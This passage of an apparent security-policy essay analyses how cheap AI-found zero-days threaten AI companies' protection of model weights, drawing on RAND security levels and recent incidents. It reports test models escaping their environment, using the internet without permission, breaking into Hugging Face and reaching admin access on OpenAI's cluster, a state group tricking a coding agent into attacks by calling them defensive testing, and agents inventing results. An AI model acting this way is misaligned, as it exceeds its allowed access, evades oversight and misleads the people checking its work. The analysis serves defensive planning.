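The models could also regain access after losing it. After the software server failed in early July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and blocked one of the models' routes, then finished rebuilding the server on 8 July. The models were back on the internet the same day. Losing an exploit would have cost an attacker much more if they had paid a broker $500,000 for it.

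The cost of the incident is unknown. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" (computing power for running them) to get out of the test environment. Outsiders had no access to the research model, and the customer version of GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that were missing from the test. So the incident does not establish that a criminal with $10,000 could have done the same in July. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to be as capable soon.

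OpenAI also pointed out that the models had attacked real systems without access to their source code. Most published figures for the cost of finding flaws concern programs that anyone can download and test, so this is evidence that AI can succeed under harder conditions. However, Hugging Face publishes much of its software, so the incident is weaker evidence about attacks on a large cloud company's private control systems.

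### How close the models came to OpenAI's weights

From 13 to 19 July, the models returned to OpenAI's own network. They gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual computers used in testing, and they reached passwords or keys stored in the cloud. OpenAI did not say in its August account whether these would have given the models access to any model weights, but it listed tighter control of access to weights among its improvements.

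Of the seven incidents, this one probably came closest to the systems that matter for weight theft. It was also unusual because the intruders started inside the company, on computers that OpenAI had given them, while an outside thief would first have had to get in. A company that tests capable models already has a possible intruder on its network, and it cannot screen or dismiss a model as it would an employee.

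One of OpenAI's teams noticed a model using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled the server failure in July did not know how much the models had been communicating. OpenAI did not start a full investigation until a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

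OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident. The system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been using the system on these tests. The system would not help against a thief who used their own model, because OpenAI could not see that model's reasoning.

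Hugging Face noticed its breach sooner, within about five days of the first break-in. It uses language models to sort through security warnings, and several warnings together revealed the attack. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

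### When the price of an exploit matters

Attackers did not need unknown flaws in three of the seven incidents. Such flaws were essential or nearly so in two, which belong to the same chain of events, and their importance in the other two is unclear. Seven incidents are too few for percentages, but they suggest that the high price of exploits was not what protected these companies before 2026, since attackers had other options whether or not they could afford an exploit.

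An attacker will usually take the cheapest way in that seems safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief could break into a company by buying a stolen password for $1,000, bribing an employee for $200,000, or using a $500,000 exploit. If the price of the exploit fell to $40,000, the cheapest way in would still cost $1,000. But if the company had fixed its logins so that stolen passwords no longer worked, the same fall in price would reduce the cost of getting in from $200,000 to $40,000. Cheap exploits therefore matter most to companies that have already dealt with the easier routes.

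Anthropic and OpenAI both describe controls, such as approval by a second person, that would prevent an attacker from reaching model weights with just one stolen password. The better those controls work, the more an attacker has to rely on software flaws or on people with access.

### Business systems and weight storage

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's sales and personnel systems, which many employees need and which depend heavily on outside suppliers. A company can put far stricter limits on the machines that hold its weights, and Anthropic says the agents did not reach them. Cathedral's 12 hours is therefore not an estimate of how long it would take to reach Anthropic's weights.

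Business data could still help someone steal the weights. Salaries and job offers might show whom to bribe and how much to offer, and internal messages might reveal who looks after the machines that hold the weights. Russian intelligence used email stolen from Microsoft to reach the company's source code. Under RAND's standard, an attack succeeds if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, so a break-in at the sales department could count as a success.

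### The breaches nobody has reported

The public cases are a poor sample of attacks on AI companies. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done. OpenAI's models made so many requests that they crashed a server, and at Hugging Face they left thousands of events in the records. The two employees are known because somebody noticed and prosecutors brought charges. A careful intelligence service would try to stay undetected, and is also the kind of attacker most likely to have a costly exploit. The public cases therefore probably understate the importance of unknown flaws in the most serious operations.

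Suppose a state broke into one AI company at the start of each year from 2023 to 2026, and each break-in had an even chance of becoming public within five years. If the chance of exposure stayed constant over time, about three of the four break-ins would still be secret at the end of 2026. This is only an illustration, because the five-year figure is RAND's median for zero-days, and intrusions may become public faster or slower.

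Companies may also know of break-ins that they haven't made public. A company that loses business data may decide it has no duty to disclose the loss, or may describe it only briefly. After OpenAI's first announcement, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report about a month later, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. By then Hugging Face had made the break-in public. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, OpenAI could largely have decided for itself whether to disclose what happened.

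## Does cheap discovery turn criminals into state-level attackers?

No public breach involves a criminal gang that used a stock of AI-found flaws to steal model weights. The case that one could do so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. AI companies decide how much protection to build by choosing which tier of attacker to stop.
2. A large supply of zero-days is part of what separates state operations (OC4 and OC5) from criminal groups (OC3).
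3. AI makes such a supply affordable to criminal groups.
4. Criminal groups lack nothing else that would stop them.

If all four are true, a system built to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups, now faces attackers its designers did not plan for.

The last premise is false as stated, because a gang with 50 zero-days still lacks the support of an intelligence service. But the conclusion could still hold, because a gang needs only one route to the weights that is within its capabilities to defeat an SL3 system. Cheap zero-days could therefore make SL3 inadequate even if no gang ever matched a state.

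The tier labels can hide this change in capability. A gang that spends its $1 million on AI stays in OC3 however capable it becomes, because RAND defines the tier by people, time and money. A company that keeps every measure on RAND's 2024 list for SL3 in place could therefore become unable to stop OC3 operations.

### Whether companies plan by tier

The premise about planning fits RAND's scheme better than the companies' current promises. Anthropic's 2025 policy named the attackers it covered, but the company has since replaced that policy. OpenAI does not name any outside attackers.

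A company that never planned around a tier of attacker can still be unprepared when the tier changes. Every company has limited money and staff, so at some point it decides that a further defence is not worth adding, and that decision depends on a guess about who might attack. The guess can go out of date whether or not it is published, but outsiders are less likely to notice if it is unpublished.

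RAND generally recommends that companies get the measures for one security level working well before spending on the next, because the cost rises steeply. A company that has to move up several levels within a few years is an exception, and may need to start early on the measures that take longest. A company that follows the usual order and has just reached SL3 will have few of the SL4 measures in place.

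RAND warned that some of the work for SL5 could take years, but attackers' tools have improved much faster. According to the online journal Just Security, the security company Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 per cent by late autumn.

### A large stock as the mark of a state

RAND's experts treated a large supply of zero-days as mainly a state's advantage, but they expected capable criminals to have a few. The premise that zero-days set states apart from criminals is therefore about how many an attacker has.

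Private companies have also held several exploits at once. RAND cites NSO Group, the Israeli spyware company, which had an exploit that for years let its customers run spyware on any iPhone. In 2022 NSO used three more iPhone exploits that needed no click from the victim. So an organisation can stockpile exploits without a state's legal powers, though NSO was a large business with government customers and far more resources than a gang of ten.

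Some of the best-known state operations used only a few zero-days. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used at least four, and so did a campaign against the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. If four are enough for a major operation, worrying about 50 may seem odd.

A larger stock of exploits is useful because it gives the attacker more choice. Few of the 50 will work on the software that a particular victim runs, and patches will disable some of those. A 2017 leak indicated that the CIA had zero-days for phones, desktop operating systems, routers and web browsers, a much wider range than any single operation would need. An attacker who can find flaws in a victim's software when needed has less use for a large stock, so the number of exploits an attacker holds is a poor measure of the danger from AI.

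### What 50 zero-days would cost to buy

The illustrative table below combines RAND's budgets with a range of zero-day prices. It assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on zero-days and can find enough of them for sale. Both assumptions favor the attacker.

| Price of one zero-day | OC3 can buy ($1 million) | OC4 can buy ($10 million) | OC5 can buy ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million (the top of RAND's range) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
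| $500,000 | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| $200,000 | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| $20,000 | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |
| $10,000 (the bottom of RAND's range) | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At $2.5 million per exploit, the criminal group can buy none and the OC4 operation can buy four. The price would have to fall by 99.2 per cent, to $20,000, for the group to afford 50. If the group kept half its money for the rest of the operation, the price would have to fall by 99.6 per cent, to $10,000.

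These percentages depend heavily on the starting price. The broker Crowdfense offers $100,000 for exploits against several makes of firewall, and a drop from that price to $20,000 is only 80 per cent. At the lowest price in RAND's range, a gang could in theory have bought 100 zero-days in 2024, though the cheapest were presumably for products that few valuable targets used. The 99.2 per cent figure applies only to the most expensive exploits, which are mostly for phones and are not the ones someone stealing model weights would need most.

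The OC4 column implies that states with large stocks of the best exploits must get most of them in ways other than buying them at the top price. Fifty zero-days at that price would cost $125 million, more than 12 times the budget of an OC4 operation. The $25.1 million that the US National Security Agency (NSA) set aside for covert purchases in 2013 would have bought only ten.

### How states get flaws without buying them

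States employ people to look for flaws, and the salaries of these researchers do not come out of the $10 million for an OC4 operation. According to reports cited by RAND, the NSA discovered EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, years before the public knew of it. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and a further $2.6 billion to training. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. None of these figures is specific to finding flaws, but each of the budgets is hundreds or thousands of times what a criminal group can spend.

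States also have time to build up a stock of exploits. If a team finds ten zero-days a year and each stays secret for five years, which is RAND's median, the team will eventually hold about 50. A criminal operation that lasts a few months cannot build up such a stock. The advantage shrinks if AI helps other people find the same flaws sooner. If each flaw stayed secret for only six months, the same team would hold five and would have to find 100 a year to hold 50.

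Governments can also use laws to obtain zero-days. China's law on reporting zero-days to the state gives the government a supply that costs it almost nothing per flaw. RAND expects the Chinese government to see most zero-days reported from China before anyone can patch them, and cites reports that the government has used such information in attacks.

Finally, states steal exploits from one another. A Chinese group used an American exploit called EpMe for at least four years before anyone discovered it.

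Cheap discovery would reduce only the part of a state's advantage that comes from skilled labour. AI can do the work of researchers whom a criminal gang could never afford to employ, but it cannot give the gang a well-placed spy or the legal power to require vulnerability reports.

### Whether a gang could find its own

Public evidence does not show that buyers are generally paying less for exploits, so the premise about affordability depends on gangs finding flaws themselves. XBOW's Chrome chain is the best test because it was a complete tool. It cost $40,000 in AI charges, or roughly $13,000 for each of its three zero-days, which is less than the $20,000 in the illustration. At the same rate, $1 million would pay for 25 chains containing a total of 75 zero-days.

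A real gang would get far fewer zero-days, because it would also have to pay for preparation and its members may be less skilled than XBOW's specialists. Ten failures like Epoch AI's $100,000 attempt on Chrome would use up the gang's budget. The flaws in a chain are also only useful together, so 75 zero-days in chains of three would give an attacker 25 ways in.

A gang would also need flaws in the software an AI company uses. It could plausibly stockpile flaws in standard products, such as Linux and firewalls, but not in private software it cannot get a copy of. Whether those flaws would be enough depends on how much of the route to the weights runs through standard products.

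Faster rediscovery of flaws would not protect defenders from a quick operation. Even if other people became ten times as likely to find the same flaws as they were in RAND's 2017 study, a gang with 50 zero-days would lose only about 12 of them in four months.

Companies and governments could try to keep the best models away from criminals. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, an article by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) on countries' dependence on foreign AI, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a gang has already downloaded. The best open-weight models are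 only about six or seven months behind the frontier.

Attackers do not yet appear to have zero-days to spare. The number Google saw in use each month rose by only slightly more than a third in 2026. The premise is a reasonable prediction for skilled gangs and standard software, but nobody has shown that any gang has close to 50 zero-days.

### What a criminal group would still lack

RAND's definition of an OC4 operation includes several things that attackers cannot easily buy or get from AI. The table's examples come from RAND, except the remarks on interception and legal cover in the last column, which are general observations.

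| What a state has | What it can do | How close criminals come |
|---|---|---|
| **Human agents** | Train people years ahead and place them in sensitive jobs | They can bribe or threaten employees, but have no trained recruits waiting |
| **Physical access** | Inspect a traveller's devices at an airport or in a hotel | Thieves broke into one Chicago data centre four times in two years |
| **Supplier compromise** | Control a supplier for decades, as the CIA and German intelligence did with the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG | They reached the American retailer Target through a heating contractor |
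| **Interception** | Tap phone lines and internet cables across a country | They have nothing on this scale |
| **Legal cover** | Protect its staff from arrest at home | They have it only where local authorities tolerate them |

Criminals already have some access to people, buildings and suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in RAND's study of algorithmic secrets rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five tiers of attacker. Those ratings are probably too high for weight theft, because an employee can give away a secret in conversation but cannot recite a model's weights. Still, criminals can use bribery and burglary too, although states have better-trained people and more time to prepare.

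Interception and legal cover are much harder to buy. They also affect whether an attacker tries at all, which RAND's feasibility scores take into account. A gang that stole a frontier model would attract the attention of several governments, so it might prefer to extort a hospital. But a gang that could not run the model could still sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the resources to use a stolen insight might pass it to someone who has them, and the same is true of weights. A state might then get a model without risking an operation of its own.

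Stuxnet shows that these other resources can matter a lot. Its four or more zero-days were not enough to reach the Iranian plant. According to press reports cited by RAND, the operation also used several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic inside with the software. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that, over 15 years, crossed into networks with no internet connection. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them.

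A criminal gang with plenty of zero-days would probably still need an insider to steal weights kept on an isolated network. But a company cannot isolate the weights of a model that serves customers online, so the gang may be able to steal those with software exploits alone.

The premise that criminals lack only exploits therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that at least one route through an SL3 system requires nothing listed in the table. This is plausible for a system connected to the internet, but no public test has shown it. The gang would also have to understand an unfamiliar network, avoid detection while exploring it, and get several terabytes of data out. All of this takes labour, which AI may also make cheaper.

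### How much of an operation AI can run

An OC3 operation has ten people for several months, while a state's OC4 operation has 100 people for a year. If "several months" means four, that is 40 person-months of labour against 1,200, or 30 times as much for the state. Much of the state's labour goes on studying the target and keeping access to it without being noticed.

The best evidence on how far AI can close this gap comes from a campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations by passing the work off as defensive testing. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from studying the targets to sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number of the break-ins succeeded.

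If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each person can direct five to ten times as much. The gang's 40 person-months would then be worth 200 to 400. That is still well short of 1,200, which would require AI to do nearly 97 per cent of the work. This calculation is crude, because it treats all work as equally difficult and assumes the state does not use AI. But it suggests the agents of 2025 could already have closed part of the gap in labour, though not the gaps in legal cover or interception.

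A state ran the campaign, but a criminal group could have done the same. Independent analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the novelty was in coordinating the AI's work on so many targets. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them. Such errors are a more serious problem for a thief who has one target and may get only one chance than for someone attacking 30 organisations.

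Tests also show falling costs and imperfect skill. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. By July, the leading American models were completing a different simulated attack in as many as seven of ten attempts.

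The National Cyber Security Centre also found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. This is probably their most important remaining weakness in stealing weights, because an SL3 system includes continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. The weakness may not last. Most tests so far have had no defenders, so developers have had little public measure of stealth, and the models' other weaknesses have faded quickly.

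In hacking challenges run by Sperisen and colleagues, one model also saved time and money by building on progress it happened to find from a different model's earlier work. If a company removes an intruder but leaves some of the damage unrepaired, the next attacker's AI may be able to start from there.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. This fits what attackers are known to have done, but it understates what AI can do. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and XBOW built its Chrome exploit in August. Neither was a criminal operation, but both used a model that was already publicly available, and OpenAI's also used an unreleased one.

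### What states gain

States can use the same models, and they may benefit more than criminals do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the broad and lasting effects on a rival country that people expected. Attackers struggle to predict an operation's effects, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. AI should help with all three, but mainly with the shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer considers the greatest limit so far.

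Sulmeyer is concerned with large-scale attacks by states, but a shortage of experts also limits theft by criminals. It limits gangs more, because a state can recruit and train experts over several years, while a gang has to manage with the people it can find.

If every attacker improves, criminals may stay as far behind states as they were in 2024. They would not become state-level attackers, because the state level would have risen too. But that gap would not help a company with an SL3 system, because its defences have to withstand whatever a gang can now do.

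A company that had reached SL4 would have a similar problem with states. RAND thought that each leading state could run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. In 2011, according to a leaked budget, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations of all kinds. If AI halved the expert labour needed for each operation, the same staff could run twice as many, and a state could target companies that had previously been too low a priority. Each operation might also be more capable than RAND assumed.

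Defenders gain from AI as well. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better threat detection, faster repair of flaws and help responding to incidents, and says that AI could let defenders work with more speed, scale and consistency than people can manage alone. Consistency may be the most valuable to an AI company, because one forgotten server can let attackers in even when the others are well secured. But a company benefits only once it has installed the fixes and acted on the warnings, and a gang with a working exploit can attack before then.

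### Many weak attempts

AI may make attacks much more common even if each one remains weak. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates risk into how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed, and how much harm results. It first estimates what each risk would be with little or no AI, as a baseline.

AI could raise the first three factors together. Suppose, using invented figures, that five gangs each attack a company twice a year, and each attack has a 2 per cent chance of success. The company should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If AI doubles the number of gangs, the number of attacks by each gang and the chance of success, the company should expect 1.6 a year, which is eight times as many because the three increases multiply.

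RAND's feasibility scores don't include the effect of repeated attempts. Even a route with the lowest score can have a 20 per cent chance of success against a company with basic security, and at that rate ten independent attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance per attempt should be much lower against an SL3 system, but repeated attempts would still raise the overall chance of success.

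However, attempts on the same company are not really independent. If a system has no weakness that the attackers' AI can find, every attempt will fail. The table compares two invented cases in which a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. In the first, the attempts are independent. In the second, there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has no findable weakness, and otherwise each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success.

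| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if the company may have no findable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |

In the second case the risk never rises above 50 per cent, however many attempts the attackers make. The company can lower that limit by removing the weakness before attackers find it. New zero-days can raise the limit, because each one may create a findable weakness in a system that had none.

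The price of an attempt hardly limits attackers any more. At £65 each, 10,000 attempts like those in the National Cyber Security Centre's test would cost £650,000. The bigger limit is that failed attempts leave traces, which defenders can use to block later ones. A gang that wants money can spread its attempts over thousands of companies and move on from any that notice. Only a handful of companies have frontier weights, so a gang that wants the weights has to keep facing the same few security teams.

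## Which protections depend on flaws being scarce

If AI makes software flaws plentiful, some of a company's protections will weaken much more than others. A patch does nothing against a flaw that nobody has reported, but a low-capacity cable carries data slowly no matter how many flaws an attacker knows. The table below sorts some of RAND's measures by what makes them work.

| Measure | What it depends on | If attackers have many unknown flaws |
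|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | The software's maker knowing about the flaw | No protection until a patch exists |
| Monitoring software | Monitoring that an intruder cannot disable | Weaker, unless separate hardware protects the records |
| Two layers of software defence | The attacker lacking a flaw for at least one of them | Much weaker |
| Fewer people and programs with access | There being less to attack | Still works |
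| Approval by several people | Honest colleagues and a sound approval system | Mostly works |
| Isolated storage | Having few or no connections to the outside | Still works |
| Hardware limits on output | The physical capacity of a connection | Still works |
| Verified hardware | Checks that a component does only what it should | Works for whatever the checks covered |

### Patching and monitoring

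RAND's deadlines for installing updates get shorter as the security level rises. At SL1, staff have two weeks to update company devices, or a month if an update is difficult or risky. At SL3, they have two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven days on the systems that run the company's services.

Few organisations are that fast. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to deal fully with a flaw on the American government's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. A company that met the seven-day deadline would be about six times as fast as that median. But attacks often begin within a day of a flaw's disclosure, so even a company that met a two-day deadline could be attacked before it had dealt with the flaw.

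Monitoring can catch an attacker who uses an unknown flaw, because it looks for unusual behaviour and does not need to recognise the flaw. An SL3 company watches for sudden increases in traffic, long connections and large outputs that are not readable text. It also frequently compares its security software with a trusted copy to detect changes. However, monitoring programs are software too, so a large stock of zero-days threatens them.

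SL4 reduces this dependence by protecting the monitoring records with hardware, such as a one-way link to a separate network where nobody can edit them. An intruder might still avoid triggering an alarm, but could not erase the evidence.

RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. A decoy could expose an intruder no matter which flaw they used, though RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

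### Fewer people, programs and connections

A company can get rid of flaws it has never found by removing the software that contains them. RAND quotes the exploit developer Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to misuse.

At SL3, the programs that handle the weights should be simple and use as little outside code as possible. Staff work through interfaces that return results without letting anyone read the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Those limits also reduce the number of employees worth bribing.

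At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights needs approval from several people each time, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights, so that other employees can see the change and object. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone.

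Requiring approval from several people protects against a dishonest employee even if software flaws become plentiful. It is less certain to stop an outside attacker, because software usually records and enforces the approvals. RAND calls it critical that no flaw in that software lets anyone skip the second approval. A company that expects flaws to be plentiful therefore has reason to examine its approval system as closely as the storage it protects.

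SL4 requires the company to keep the weights only in protected setups, separate from its other systems, and to route every outside connection through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. At SL5, the company trains and studies models on a network with no outside connection. Up to 50 gigabytes of data a month may leave, but several people have to review each transfer, and the device that carries it can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

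For models that serve customers, RAND proposes a tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and run the model but be physically unable to output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such module. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked its development eighth among the most important priorities in AI security.

RAND ranked confidential computing fourth. This technique keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, which runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique mattered, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips.

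Hardware can have flaws too. SL4 requires an audit of the source code of all hardware the company uses, and RAND identified AI chips and network cards as particularly large gaps. SL5 adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification. A proof rules out whole classes of flaw, including ones nobody has thought to look for, but only if the specification covers them.

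### How slowly the data leaves

Limits on output work because the weights are large. At SL4, the continuous connections out of a protected setup can together carry only a small share of the weights' size each year. RAND gives 5 per cent as an example, and at that rate a full copy would take 20 years. Hardware sets the limit, for instance through low-capacity cables, so a software flaw cannot raise it.

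The stored size of a model can make the limit look safer than it is. RAND warns that a copy with less precise weights may still perform decently, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the stored size, which would reduce the 20 years to two.

SL3 has a looser version, which applies only to some interfaces and does not need special hardware. RAND suggests keeping total yearly output below 1 per cent of the weights' size, and mentions a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. A company that used quotas would therefore also need to enforce a much lower limit on the total.

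### Two, four and eight layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would "remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". The team tests each layer separately and treats the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, so that a company can't ignore a broken layer because it has others.

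RAND requires more layers when it expects the attacker to have more flaws: two against attackers with occasional access to zero-days, four against those with many, and eight against those who can produce them at a high pace. It gives no calculation for these numbers. But if AI gave criminal groups many zero-days, RAND's reason for requiring four layers would apply to them too, so SL3 would need at least four.

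More layers may not be enough if flaws become very cheap. As an invented example, suppose getting past each layer costs an attacker the price of one flaw, initially $500,000.

| Layers | Cost at $500,000 each | After a 90% fall in price | After a 99% fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $4,000,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

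Going from two layers to eight multiplies the attacker's cost by four, but a 99 per cent fall in price divides it by 100. Eight layers would then cost the attacker $40,000, compared with $1 million for two layers before the fall. The company would need 200 layers to bring the cost back to $1 million.

A 90 per cent fall in exploit costs is closer to the best current evidence, since XBOW's Chrome exploit suggests that an experienced team's costs have fallen roughly tenfold. With a fall of that size, getting past eight layers would still cost less than half of an OC3 group's $1 million budget.

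The result changes if getting past a layer requires something other than a flaw. Suppose a company has only two layers, and an attacker can get past one of them only by bribing an employee, which would cost $200,000. After the 99 per cent fall in the price of flaws, the attacker would pay $205,000 to get past both, about five times the cost of getting past eight layers that require only flaws.

The number of zero-days an attacker holds matters as well as their price. In the earlier illustration, where each zero-day had a 5 per cent chance of defeating a given layer, an attacker with 50 had an 85 per cent chance of getting past two layers. Four layers would reduce that to 73 per cent and eight to 53 per cent. For an attacker with two zero-days, going from two layers to four would reduce the chance from about 1 per cent to one in 11,000.

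Both illustrations leave out detection. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting an intruder, two layers would have a 51 per cent chance and eight would have a 94 per cent chance. This may be the best argument for adding software layers when flaws are cheap, provided that the monitoring does not fail along with the layers.

### Layers that share software

Two security products from different companies may share an operating system, a login service or open-source code, so a single flaw in the shared part could defeat both.

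Suppose each of two layers has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the layers are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01 per cent. If they share an operating system with a 0.5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 per cent, or 50 times as high. Adding six more layers on the same operating system would not bring the chance that they all fail below 0.5 per cent.

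A company that counts its layers therefore also has to list what they have in common. This is hard because buyers may not know which outside code a product contains. SL3 requires an inventory of all the software on the company's devices, and SL4 requires checks on the origins of all software, including the programs it depends on.

Buying from different suppliers can help. Under the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" for encryption, data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a mistake in one supplier's product does not expose the data. But a more varied system is also more complicated to run, and staff may make more mistakes setting it up.

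### What the SL5 Standard would have companies prepare

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out what companies would have to start preparing now to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centres. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though this does not mean that they endorse it.

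The March 2026 draft contains 43 controls in ten groups, adapted from the American government's standard catalogue of security controls. Eleven concern protecting systems and communications, and nine concern suppliers. The draft has no dedicated control for patching, presumably because it covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing standards. As a result, most of its controls would remain useful if flaws were no longer scarce.

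The preparations fall mainly into three areas:

- **Buildings:** Staff would work with protected models in rooms shielded against leaking radio signals, with no wireless devices and with double doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.
- **Hardware:** AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them. Companies need to ask for this before the chip's design is final, because it is too late to add such features afterwards.
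- **Staff:** Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. People at the top two levels would go through interviews, as would their references, and the company would screen those at the top level again every 13 months.

The company would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, as in RAND's scheme. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to work even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the results that researchers need to take out.

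The draft is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, for which using a model internally would be worth more than selling access to it. A company could follow the whole draft and still need another way to protect the weights of its released models.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up with the best closed models at hacking. A company that waited for a closed model to show a new hacking ability before starting to prepare might therefore not be ready until anyone could download a comparable model.

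Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a leading state, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. They point out that parts of the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that chip makers' plans do not cover physical attacks.

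### Nevo's national effort

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the American government lead a two-to-three-year programme to develop the missing technology. Nevo was also the first author of RAND's 2024 study and a senior author of the paper by Gekker and colleagues, so the similar priorities in these documents do not independently confirm one another.

Nevo expects AI to strengthen both states and attackers with fewer resources. Attackers could gain an advantage for a time, because they can start using a new tool at once, while a company has to evaluate it, approve it and install it on critical systems. Nevo also argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind rivals that spend less.

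The programme would cover software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared services such as threat intelligence. Its software projects are the most relevant to flaws that are cheap to find. DARPA, the American military's research agency, would develop tools that rewrite existing programs to make them more secure without changing what they do, and would try to make formal verification usable by people without special training. Both projects would reduce the number of flaws, so they would help even if attackers could find the ones that remained.

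Nevo also wants American intelligence agencies and military hackers to test important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and borrowed employee accounts. No private tester could fully imitate such an attack. The tests would show whether a company's defences still work when the attacker uses unknown flaws, which no public test of a frontier company has shown.

The most expensive part of Nevo's plan is building highly secure data centres, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones. These sites would mainly protect models against leading states, and would do little to protect the many weights that stay in ordinary data centres, where poorer attackers are more likely to succeed.

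### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix flaws, not on how quickly AI could find them.

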